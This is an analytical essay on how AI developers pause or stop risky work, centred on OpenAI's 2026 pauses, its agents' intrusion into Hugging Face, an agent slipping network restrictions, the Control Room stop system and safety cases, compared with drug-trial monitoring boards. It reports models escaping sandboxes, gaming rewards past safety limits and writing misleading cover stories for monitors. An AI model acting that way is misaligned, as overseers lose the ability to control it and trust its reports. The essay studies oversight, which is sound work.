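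The main advantage of depth as a measure is that engineers can calculate it from the plans. A developer that had set a maximum depth could therefore reject a design before pretraining, when abandoning it wastes the least.

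## OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026

OpenAI released Astra although it knew the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. But in the same months it paused several parts of its research for safety reasons, and in late September it decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The pauses and the shelving are the best recent evidence that an AI developer will stop when it finds a problem.

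### What OpenAI stopped between July and October

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computer systems during a security test. According to KTVU, OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, about a week after Hugging Face detected the intrusion. OpenAI described its response in an 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It first stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

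OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause it strengthened its research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. Until then it had mainly monitored the jobs it considered riskiest and had left some tool-using jobs unmonitored. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

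OpenAI's own tests of Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack, raised another concern. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, OpenAI paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements and told the White House that it would delay the release. Its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

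OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and look for evidence that the models behaved well. On 1 September, OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

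On 20 September an agent in training got past its network restrictions. OpenAI ended that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference [running trained models] with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. By then OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

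| When | What OpenAI stopped | What continued | What ended the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Advanced models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | Jobs without those abilities | A check of each job under new controls |
| Two weeks in the summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Security work and other kinds of training | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
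| From 7 August | Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met it | Moving each job to more secure systems |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs and tests | New safety and security requirements |
| After 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Work on less capable models | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attempts to break the system |
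| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Development of the Astra line | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

In its August and September statements, OpenAI wrote that "we" had paused or restarted the work, without naming an executive or a committee. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the safety staff ordered the stops or had to persuade somebody who was also responsible for launching the product. OpenAI was more specific about emergencies. If its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

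### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI rates a model Critical for hacking if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. Experts had watched it break through the defences of a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, and it had found two unknown flaws during an automated test.

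The August announcement shows that OpenAI paused work on Astra before it was sure of the danger, which it confirmed three and a half weeks later. It could have continued as usual while it ran more tests. Anthropic had also acted before it was sure when it applied its ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

But the framework allows OpenAI to release a model rated Critical if the company itself judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI decided that they did in this case, limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and released the model two days after confirming the rating. It therefore responded to the finding with both a delay and restricted access.

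In tests of its safeguards that tried to trick the model into helping with an attack, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would still have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). This is why OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

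OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, which gives a model very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. A clean result is more reassuring when it comes from many tests, since even 100 tests without an attempt would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. A model that recognised the trap would also get a perfect score, which is harder to rule out when the model writes down less of its reasoning.

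### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. KTVU reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal story, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

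Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date", partly because it was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within those limits. The next version fell short in the same area. A developer therefore can't assume that good behaviour carries over from one version to the next, even under the same name.

Researchers appear to have noticed a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra and convinced the people in charge of its release. OpenAI then withheld the model before the public could use it. Experts who found the April 2025 update to GPT-4o slightly off did not stop its release, but they had only an impression, whereas the concerns about Astra were based on behaviour observed in tests. OpenAI had also just been through two embarrassing escapes by its own agents.

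Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a document of 18 November, said it had postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria. The day before, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use and for other companies' products, 50 days after shelving the earlier version.

How much OpenAI gave up depends on whether it kept the pretrained model behind GPT-6.1. If it built GPT-6.2 Astra from that model, it redesigned the last part of training and lost a few weeks of sales. If it discarded the model, it gave up something much more expensive. In either case, it abandoned at most one version of a product and kept developing the line.

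### The alert that took two and a half hours to act on

The September incident shows that a developer can have trouble stopping a problem it has already detected. OpenAI had told the agent to find obscure information without using the internet. When its searches failed, the agent tested its restrictions, reached a public chatbot and asked it for help 18 times. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic stop did not work and that staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

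OpenAI says that the monitor detected the incident. The company had already said in August that staff should pause a job after 30 minutes if they could not rule out a serious breach. If that rule covered this alert, the run lasted five times as long as it should have.

The right fix depends on how staff spent the two and a half hours. If they decided early to stop the run but could not find a way, they needed a better switch. If they spent most of the time debating whether the breach was real or serious enough to stop the run, they needed a clearer rule, or one person with authority to apply it, more than a faster switch.

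This delay seems to have done little damage, because the agent only asked a chatbot for help with its task. An agent with Astra's hacking abilities and a more harmful goal could do far more damage in the same time.

### How Control Room works

On 9 November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains the procedure:

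1. A researcher starts a job, such as a reinforcement learning experiment, and the job's code requests an identification number from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If somebody has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

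OpenAI put the control in the inference engines because researchers write many different programs and change them often, so some off switches would fail if each program had to contain its own. With Control Room, the rest of a program can keep running after a stop but gets no more output from the model. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request until it recovers. When OpenAI announced the system, this safeguard already covered research on its most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days, according to The Insider. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

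Stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds because the engines store recent permissions instead of checking them again for every request. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only when the order to stop arrives. Under the targets OpenAI set in August, an alert could take 30 minutes to appear and staff could take another 30 to assess it, in which case the switch accounts for only about 1 per cent of the total time.

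A monitor can also stop a job directly through Control Room, which could remove the wait for a human decision, but it will stop some harmless jobs too. Suppose 5 of 100 alerts are real and each alert takes half an hour to review. Letting the jobs run during review gives the dangerous ones 2.5 extra hours in total, while stopping them all delays the harmless ones by a total of 47.5 hours. Stopping first is then worthwhile if an hour of unauthorised activity does more than 19 times as much damage as an hour's delay to an experiment.

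That seems likely for an agent that has escaped onto the internet. But if only 1 alert in 1,000 were real, the ratio would have to be 999, and researchers would press hard for permission to ignore the monitor. OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room or how many false alerts lead to a stop, according to CIOL, so outsiders can't judge whether stopping first would be practical.

### OpenAI's safety-case rule

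Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case, which is a written and reviewed argument that a specific activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI had moved towards this rule on 28 September, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. It called full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star".

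The rule requires a researcher who wants to run a job to make a safety case for it first, so a doubt that nobody can answer counts against going ahead. When OpenAI considered the GPT-4o update, the burden of proof was instead on the testers who felt uneasy about it.

In September, OpenAI learned that a safety case can still be wrong. Its case for the training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model reached the internet and the monitoring detected it, but detection protects people only if somebody then stops the run, which took two and a half hours. A reviewer might have found this weakness in advance by asking what would happen in the hour after an alert.

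Still, the written assumptions were useful once one of them failed. OpenAI could cite a specific statement that was no longer true as its reason for stopping. It could also state the conditions for resuming, which were confirmation that it had closed the gap, followed by new attempts to break the system. A broken assumption is harder for managers to argue away than a general sense that something has gone wrong.

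The rule's effect will depend on who approves the cases. Researchers who want to start an experiment have a reason to accept a weak argument, and so does a manager whose deadline depends on the experiment.

### Did the warnings change OpenAI's conduct?

On a favourable reading, OpenAI changed how it works because it believed the warnings. At a security conference in the week of the August announcement, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, said it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Besides the temporary pauses, OpenAI accepted continuing monitoring, which adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If OpenAI had a fixed amount of computing power and monitored all of its work, its output would fall by a sixth, equivalent to losing about 61 days a year. The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total and covered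 only part of its work.

OpenAI also no longer connects the training environments of its most advanced models to the live internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarises OpenAI's 18 November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The change seems permanent, and it is a real sacrifice because agents that will later work online could learn a lot from practising there. If it lasts, it is the company's clearest abandonment of a design in 2026.

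Sceptics can answer that OpenAI slowed down only after public damage and did not change its basic approach. The first pauses followed an attack on another company, and the September pause followed a second escape. After each pause, OpenAI returned to large-scale reinforcement learning on increasingly capable agents, with stronger containment. It restarted its largest run only ten days after announcing that the run was on hold.

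California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes a similar view in a lawsuit filed in November. The state counts about 80 incidents of "loss of control" and alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and a count of incidents also depends partly on how hard a company looks for them.

The firms in ITPro's title are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They will assess OpenAI's work from inside the company. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which the company had put on hold in August. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. Boise State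 Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that Altman had promised outsiders "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors may ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

The August rating and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are the best evidence against the sceptics, because both began with internal findings about models that had not caused the July attack. However, governments and journalists were watching OpenAI closely at the time, which may have made it more cautious without changing what it values. The developer in the earlier example, which stands to gain 10 and bears 5 per cent of the harm, accepts a risk of up to 17 per cent. If lawsuits and public anger raise its share of the harm to 20 per cent, its possible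 loss grows from 50 to 200, and it will accept a risk of only about 5 per cent (10/210).

If this explanation is right, OpenAI's limit would rise again when people lost interest. The sceptical reading is right about the larger strategy, since OpenAI mostly delayed, patched and restricted a line of models it kept developing. But OpenAI did act on warnings it could have ignored, including at least one about a product nearly ready for sale. The better test will be whether it withholds another finished model after a year without a public incident, while a competitor is ahead.

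### Staff who doubt that the next models can be released

Some people at the leading companies think the next problem will be too large to fix with delays and patches. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of 24 November, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some of the sources think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

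They gave two main reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning makes models better at gaming their rewards, including by getting around safety restrictions when that earns a higher score. The second is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people and programs that monitor them. This second claim goes well beyond what OpenAI reported about Astra, whose notes became shorter but remained generally understandable. If it is accurate, reading a model's reasoning could be worse than having no reasoning to read, because it could give a developer false confidence.

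It is hard to know how common these fears are. Two dozen people would be a tiny fraction of the two companies' staff even if they all worked there, and some work elsewhere. Worried employees also have more reason than contented ones to call a journalist. Their warnings are still worth taking seriously, because they describe models that outsiders cannot test.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that company might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to its delay in pretraining a model. Neither company announced a general halt. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. This is hard to reconcile with the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, in which OpenAI did listen to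 its researchers. But executives may accept a two-month delay more easily than the idea that a model should never be sold.

One option under debate is for companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell only limited products based on them. Anthropic's spokesperson warned that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face during an internal test in July supports this. OpenAI employees can also give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code. Keeping models internal would protect the public from misuse by customers, but less from a model that acts on its own. It would also leave the most dangerous systems visible only to the people who profit from them.

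Within hours, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called waiting until the following year to act "absolutely indefensible", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI's leaders have since argued that companies should not have to make these decisions alone. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Before a model passed a set level, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. At the first level, this would mainly mean showing that it could still monitor the model. OpenAI cited its own pause as an example of the problem, saying that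 it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other companies applied similar standards.

The company wants to base the levels largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. Developers can calculate perplexity during pretraining, before a model learns to act as an agent, so they could stop at one of the cheaper stages.

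Pachocki acknowledges that companies would struggle to compare their figures and that perplexity misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. The second problem is serious because two models with the same perplexity could have very different abilities after reinforcement learning, the stage at which OpenAI's agent escaped in September. Partly for this reason, OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other tests. It has published its own figures, but it calculated them on internal code that outsiders can't check, and it has left open who would enforce the limits.

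## Drug trials: outside committees that can recommend stopping

OpenAI's proposal for shared limits leaves open who would enforce them. Drug companies have an arrangement for part of this problem. When a company tests a drug on thousands of patients, a committee of outsiders usually watches the results as they come in and can recommend that the trial stop. In 2006, such a committee led Pfizer to give up one of its most promising drugs within about a day. But the painkiller Vioxx stayed on sale for four years after a trial with a similar committee found more heart attacks among people taking it.

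### How Pfizer ended torcetrapib

Pfizer hoped that torcetrapib would prevent heart attacks by raising HDL, the "good" form of cholesterol. The company wanted to apply for approval in late 2007, before it lost the patent on its best-known cholesterol drug, Lipitor (atorvastatin). Its main trial, ILLUMINATE, compared 7,533 patients who took torcetrapib and atorvastatin with 7,534 who took atorvastatin and a placebo. After a year, HDL had risen by 72 per cent in the torcetrapib group and "bad" cholesterol had fallen by 25 per cent (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007, *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*).

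The end came quickly, as Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006) and Patient Care's *Mortality in Phase III Trial Pulls Plug on HDL-Booster* reported at the time:

- Late October 2006: the monitoring committee finished a full quarterly review and said the trial could continue.
- Thursday 30 November: Pfizer told investors that the combination would "greatly benefit" patients at risk of heart disease.
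- Friday 1 December: at its monthly review, the committee counted 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the other.
- Saturday 2 December: Pfizer told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at 4 p.m. that it was stopping the trial, and announced that night that it was ending development of the drug.

Patient Care reported that Pfizer heard on Friday night. According to a research institute's statement, carried in Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007), nobody at Pfizer had access to the data before Saturday. On either account, the company took about a day at most to act. It also ended every other torcetrapib trial.

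The counts of 82 and 51 were interim. In the final results, 1.2 per cent of the torcetrapib group and 0.8 per cent of the other group died, or roughly 90 and 60 people, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010). Barter and colleagues estimated that torcetrapib raised the risk of death by 58 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 14 to 119 per cent).

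Pfizer stopped without knowing why patients had died. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure, but patients whose blood pressure rose more were less likely to die than the others. The drug group also had more deaths from cancer (24 against 14) and infection (9 against 0), which Rader (2007), in *Illuminating HDL*, found hard to explain. Because the trial compared deaths in two otherwise similar groups, nobody had to settle the cause before acting. OpenAI and its critics, by contrast, still disagree about whether looping made Astra harder to monitor.

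Pfizer abandoned the compound for good, but other companies kept testing drugs that work on the same protein. Two of them failed. Abandoning the whole approach in 2006 would still have been a mistake, because a third drug, anacetrapib, reduced major coronary events in a trial of 30,449 people, according to *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events*.

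### Who sits on a monitoring committee

In a blinded trial, patients, their doctors and the company paying for the trial (the sponsor) don't know who is getting the new drug. This prevents their hopes from affecting the results, but it also means they could miss a growing number of deaths in one group. A data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, watches for this.

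In *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials*, DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) describe how such committees work. Members must not represent the sponsor or the doctors running the trial, and should own no shares in the sponsor. They receive ordinary consultants' fees. Company representatives may attend the first part of a meeting, but the members then meet privately to review the results for each group in the trial. Usually, only the members and the statisticians who prepare these results see them. In *Maintaining confidentiality of interim data to enhance trial integrity and credibility*, Fleming, Sharples and colleagues (2008) found that trials do not always restrict access in this way.

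A committee needs expertise in the disease as well as independence. After Pfizer's torcetrapib trial, two cardiologists recommended at most five members, all clinicians or statisticians who know the field well, according to PharmaTimes' *Responsibilities weigh heavily on DSMBs* (2007). A small committee can confer quickly. DeMets notes in *Futility approaches to interim monitoring by data monitoring committees* that many committees meet only once or twice a year. The monthly reviews in the torcetrapib trial were therefore unusually frequent.

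### How a stopping boundary works

Before the trial starts, the committee and the sponsor normally write down how large a difference between the groups should lead the committee to recommend stopping. This stopping boundary is a precommitment, like the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped, except that outsiders check whether the results have crossed it.

Take an invented trial with two groups of equal size. The committee looks at the results after every 40 deaths, up to 200. If the drug has no effect on survival, each death is as likely to occur in one group as in the other, and the gap between the groups after N deaths has a standard deviation of √N. A popular boundary, devised by O'Brien and Fleming, tells a committee that plans five looks to stop when

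gap ≥ 2.04 × √200 ≈ 29 deaths

The gap must be an even number when the total is even, so in practice it has to reach 30.

| Deaths so far | Smallest gap that crosses the boundary | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 against 5 | 4.7 |
| 80 | 55 against 25 | 3.4 |
| 120 | 75 against 45 | 2.7 |
| 160 | 95 against 65 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 115 against 85 | 2.1 |

The boundary demands a very lopsided result at first, when a few deaths can easily mislead, and a less lopsided one later.

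Suppose the first look finds 27 deaths in the drug group and 13 in the other. A committee with no rule might stop the trial, though a drug with no effect would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 4 per cent of the time. If a committee looked five times and stopped at any gap so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time, it would wrongly stop about 14 per cent of trials of drugs with no effect. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary reduces this to about 5 per cent.

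Now suppose the third look finds 76 deaths in the drug group and 44 in the other. The gap of 32 crosses the boundary. A sponsor that had not set a boundary could point out that the first two looks were inconclusive and ask for one more. If 60 per cent of deaths occur in the drug group because the drug is harmful, the next 40 deaths will on average split 24 to 16, so each extra look leads to about 8 extra deaths. With a boundary in place, the sponsor would have to explain why a number it had accepted in advance no longer applied.

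DeMets and colleagues review trials in which both situations occurred. In ISIS-1, which tested the heart drug atenolol, an early analysis found that deaths were two standard deviations higher among treated patients. The committee let the trial continue, and results from 16,000 patients showed that atenolol reduced deaths by 15 per cent. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 56 patients given one of two drugs that many doctors already prescribed died, compared with 22 on placebo. The results quickly crossed the boundary, and the committee recommended stopping when less than a fifth of the expected deaths had been recorded.

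Trials often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. In a trial of metoprolol for heart failure, the committee could recommend stopping early for benefit only at a difference of 3.5 standard errors, but for harm at between 2.6 and 2.3. Doctors had suspected that the drug might be dangerous for these patients.

In Pfizer's trial, the boundary was a difference in deaths with a p-value of 0.01, so a harmless drug would produce a gap that large only 1 per cent of the time. The count was 82 deaths against 51, a gap of 31 in 133. By the method used above, that is 2.7 standard deviations, which gives a p-value of about 0.007. If the count had been 81 against 52, the p-value would have been about 0.012, and the committee might have waited another month.

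### The price of waiting for proof

When a committee follows a stopping boundary to avoid ending a trial in panic, some patients may die before the evidence is strong enough to stop. The committee for a trial of vesnarinone, a heart-failure drug, let the trial continue after it had become extremely unlikely that the drug would save lives. An earlier, smaller trial had suggested that vesnarinone more than halved deaths, and the committee wanted a result that doctors would accept. By the end, 292 patients on the higher dose had died, compared with 242 on placebo.

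The cardiologists quoted by PharmaTimes defended the same kind of patience in the torcetrapib trial. They called it "simplistic" to conclude that the trial had caused 31 unnecessary deaths, because the difference could still have been due to chance, and stopping a good drug too early would harm far more patients later. This is a good reason to wait for convincing evidence, but a weaker reason to watch only deaths, because heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure can reveal harm sooner.

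DeMets and colleagues therefore treat stopping boundaries as guidelines. In CARET, which tested whether beta-carotene could prevent lung cancer, the committee recommended stopping 21 months early because a Finnish trial had just found similar harm. CARET's own results had not crossed the boundary. Such discretion is less dangerous than a sponsor's because the committee's members have no financial stake in the drug.

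### Why sponsors seldom ignore the committee

The monitoring committee only advises, so Pfizer could legally have rejected its recommendation. But the committee first told the trial's steering committee, which included outside doctors. Once those doctors knew, they could hardly go on giving patients the drug, and a sponsor can't run a trial without doctors. Pfizer would also have had to report the deaths to the FDA and explain why it had continued past a boundary written into its own plan. The family of any patient who died after that would have had a strong case for a lawsuit.

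Stopping also made commercial sense. Pfizer needed the trial to show that torcetrapib prevented deaths and heart attacks, and the FDA was very unlikely to approve a drug that increased both. In terms of the earlier model of a developer's launch decision, the regulator had removed most of the benefit of going ahead.

The committee still shortened the trial considerably. The trial was meant to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years, and it ended after a median of 550 days. If torcetrapib had kept causing extra deaths at the same rate, there would have been about 60 more over the remaining three years.

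Sponsors can more easily resist advice that is less clear. *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention* says that committees often split when they vote on stopping, and suggests consulting a second group of advisers. That could help an uncertain sponsor, but it could also give a sponsor that is reluctant to stop another chance to get the answer it wants.

### Vioxx and the missing boundary

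Merck began selling rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. It was supposed to relieve pain with less damage to the stomach than older drugs. To show this, Merck ran the VIGOR trial, in which 4,047 people with rheumatoid arthritis took rofecoxib and 4,029 took an older painkiller, naproxen. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported that serious stomach problems were half as common with rofecoxib as with naproxen. But 0.4 per cent of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of the naproxen group.

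Bombardier and colleagues presented the result as a reduction in heart attacks with naproxen, and both they and Merck suggested that naproxen had protected people's hearts. This was a reasonable idea, because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot, and rofecoxib doesn't. But VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen was preventing heart attacks or rofecoxib was causing them.

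The size of the difference should have raised doubts that naproxen's protective effect could explain it. The published percentages came from 17 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group and 4 in the naproxen group, but *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) revealed that the article had left out three more, all in the rofecoxib group. With 20 against 4, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 per cent of heart attacks to explain the whole gap. Large trials of aspirin have usually found much smaller reductions.

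Curfman and his fellow editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* said that at least two of the authors had known about the three missing cases more than four months before publication. Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, said in a published reply to Krumholz, Ross and colleagues' *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007) that the cases came after a cut-off date and that Merck had presented them publicly to FDA advisers in February 2001. He also pointed out that lawyers suing Merck had employed the article's authors as consultants.

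VIGOR had an independent monitoring committee too, so having one was not enough. The two trials differed in other ways:

| | Torcetrapib trial | VIGOR |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Heart attacks, strokes and related events | Stomach problems |
| Comparison | Placebo, with atorvastatin in both groups | Another active drug |
| Plan for the harm that appeared | Boundary on deaths | No separate analysis of heart problems |
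| Was the drug on sale? | No | Yes |
| Time from signal to withdrawal | About a day | Four years |

Mayer said VIGOR's committee consisted of rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician, and called this a fitting choice for a study of stomach problems. It was, but the committee had no heart specialist when the unexpected harm turned out to involve the heart. The researchers already knew that rofecoxib might lead to more clots than naproxen, and they collected data on heart problems to combine with data from other trials later.

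If Merck had applied Pfizer's p-value threshold of 0.01 to heart attacks, even the lower count of 17 against 4 would have met it, with a p-value of about 0.007. That would have been a good reason to start a large placebo-controlled trial designed to measure heart attacks. It would not have proved that Merck should withdraw the drug, because it is easy to choose the right outcome in hindsight and total deaths were similar in VIGOR's two groups.

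Merck also had evidence from placebo-controlled trials. It had completed 21 of them by December 2000, and a later analysis found a higher risk of clots or death with rofecoxib, according to HCPLive's *Vioxx Adverse Events May Have Been Identified Years Earlier*. Sales of the drug reached $2 billion a year. The label gained a warning about heart risks in April 2002, nearly two years after Merck sent the VIGOR results to the FDA, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

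Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after the placebo-controlled APPROVe trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people who had taken the drug for over 18 months. Because the comparison group took a placebo, Merck could not attribute the difference to naproxen protecting the heart, as it had when an earlier trial compared the two drugs. BTW Media reports that the trial's safety monitors and steering committee acted before Merck did.

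More than 80 million people had taken Vioxx by then. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* multiplies that number by the 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients in APPROVe, which gives a possible 1.3 million. This estimate is probably too high, because many people took Vioxx for much less time than the trial's participants did, but even a tenth of it would be 130,000 heart attacks or strokes.

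### Which companies drop weak drugs

A company with other products can more easily give one up. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) compared how established companies and younger ones that had not yet developed a successful drug handled 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. The younger companies were more likely to advance a drug from Phase I, the first small trials in people, to Phase II, which tests whether the drug seems to work. But their Phase II results were worse, and their drugs were less likely to go on to Phase III or win approval.

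Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers with only one viable drug were reluctant to abandon it. If the younger companies' drugs were just weaker, one would expect them to drop more after Phase I, but they dropped fewer. The gap was also larger among younger companies with plenty of cash, which suggests that managers carried on partly because they could afford to. Most of these drugs failed because they did not work well enough, so the study is evidence about reluctance to stop in general and only indirectly about safety.

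OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the younger companies in that each depends heavily on a single line of models. Google had its search business to protect when it held back LaMDA.

AstraZeneca found that its targets had encouraged scientists to move many drugs forward instead of asking whether each one was likely to succeed. From about 2011 it judged projects by whether they had the right biological target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential, and tried to reward "truth-seeking" over progress. *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* (Morgan, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reported that the share of drug candidates that made it through Phase III rose from 4 per cent in 2005–2010 to 19 per cent in 2012–2016.

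The improvement is large, but AstraZeneca was assessing its own reform, had no comparison group, and changed much else about its research in those years. The comparison also starts from a bad period, so some recovery was likely even without the reform.

A higher success rate doesn't always mean more successful drugs. Suppose a company starts with 100 candidates, of which 4 would succeed. If it drops 80 of the failures early, its success rate rises to 20 per cent, and it saves a lot of money without losing a useful drug. If it is too cautious and drops 90 candidates, including 2 of the good ones, its success rate still rises to 20 per cent, but patients get half as many new drugs. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how many drugs succeeded and what became of the ones the company dropped.

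### What AI developers could copy

Ordinary harms from chatbots can be studied much as drug companies study side effects. OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update had a control group because some users kept the old version. Like VIGOR, the test measured the benefit the company hoped for but set no limit on the harm that mattered.

OpenAI could have run a test large enough to detect serious harm. As the earlier example showed, a test of 10,000 people would be too small to detect a 50% rise in cases of psychosis or mania caused by a flattering model. At the same rates, a test with about 95,000 users in each group would produce roughly 100 cases in a week among users of the flattering model and 66 in the other group. That difference is just enough to reach Pfizer's boundary of 0.01, so a test of this size would have about an even chance of crossing it. It would need only about 1 in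 2,600 of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time, though OpenAI would also have had to search their conversations for signs of distress.

This method doesn't work for a catastrophe that must never happen even once. A committee would have to count something else, such as how often an agent tries to escape during tests. Such substitutes can mislead. Torcetrapib changed cholesterol levels exactly as Pfizer wanted, but more patients died. There may also be no control group, because a model that makes cyberattacks easier can harm people who never use it.

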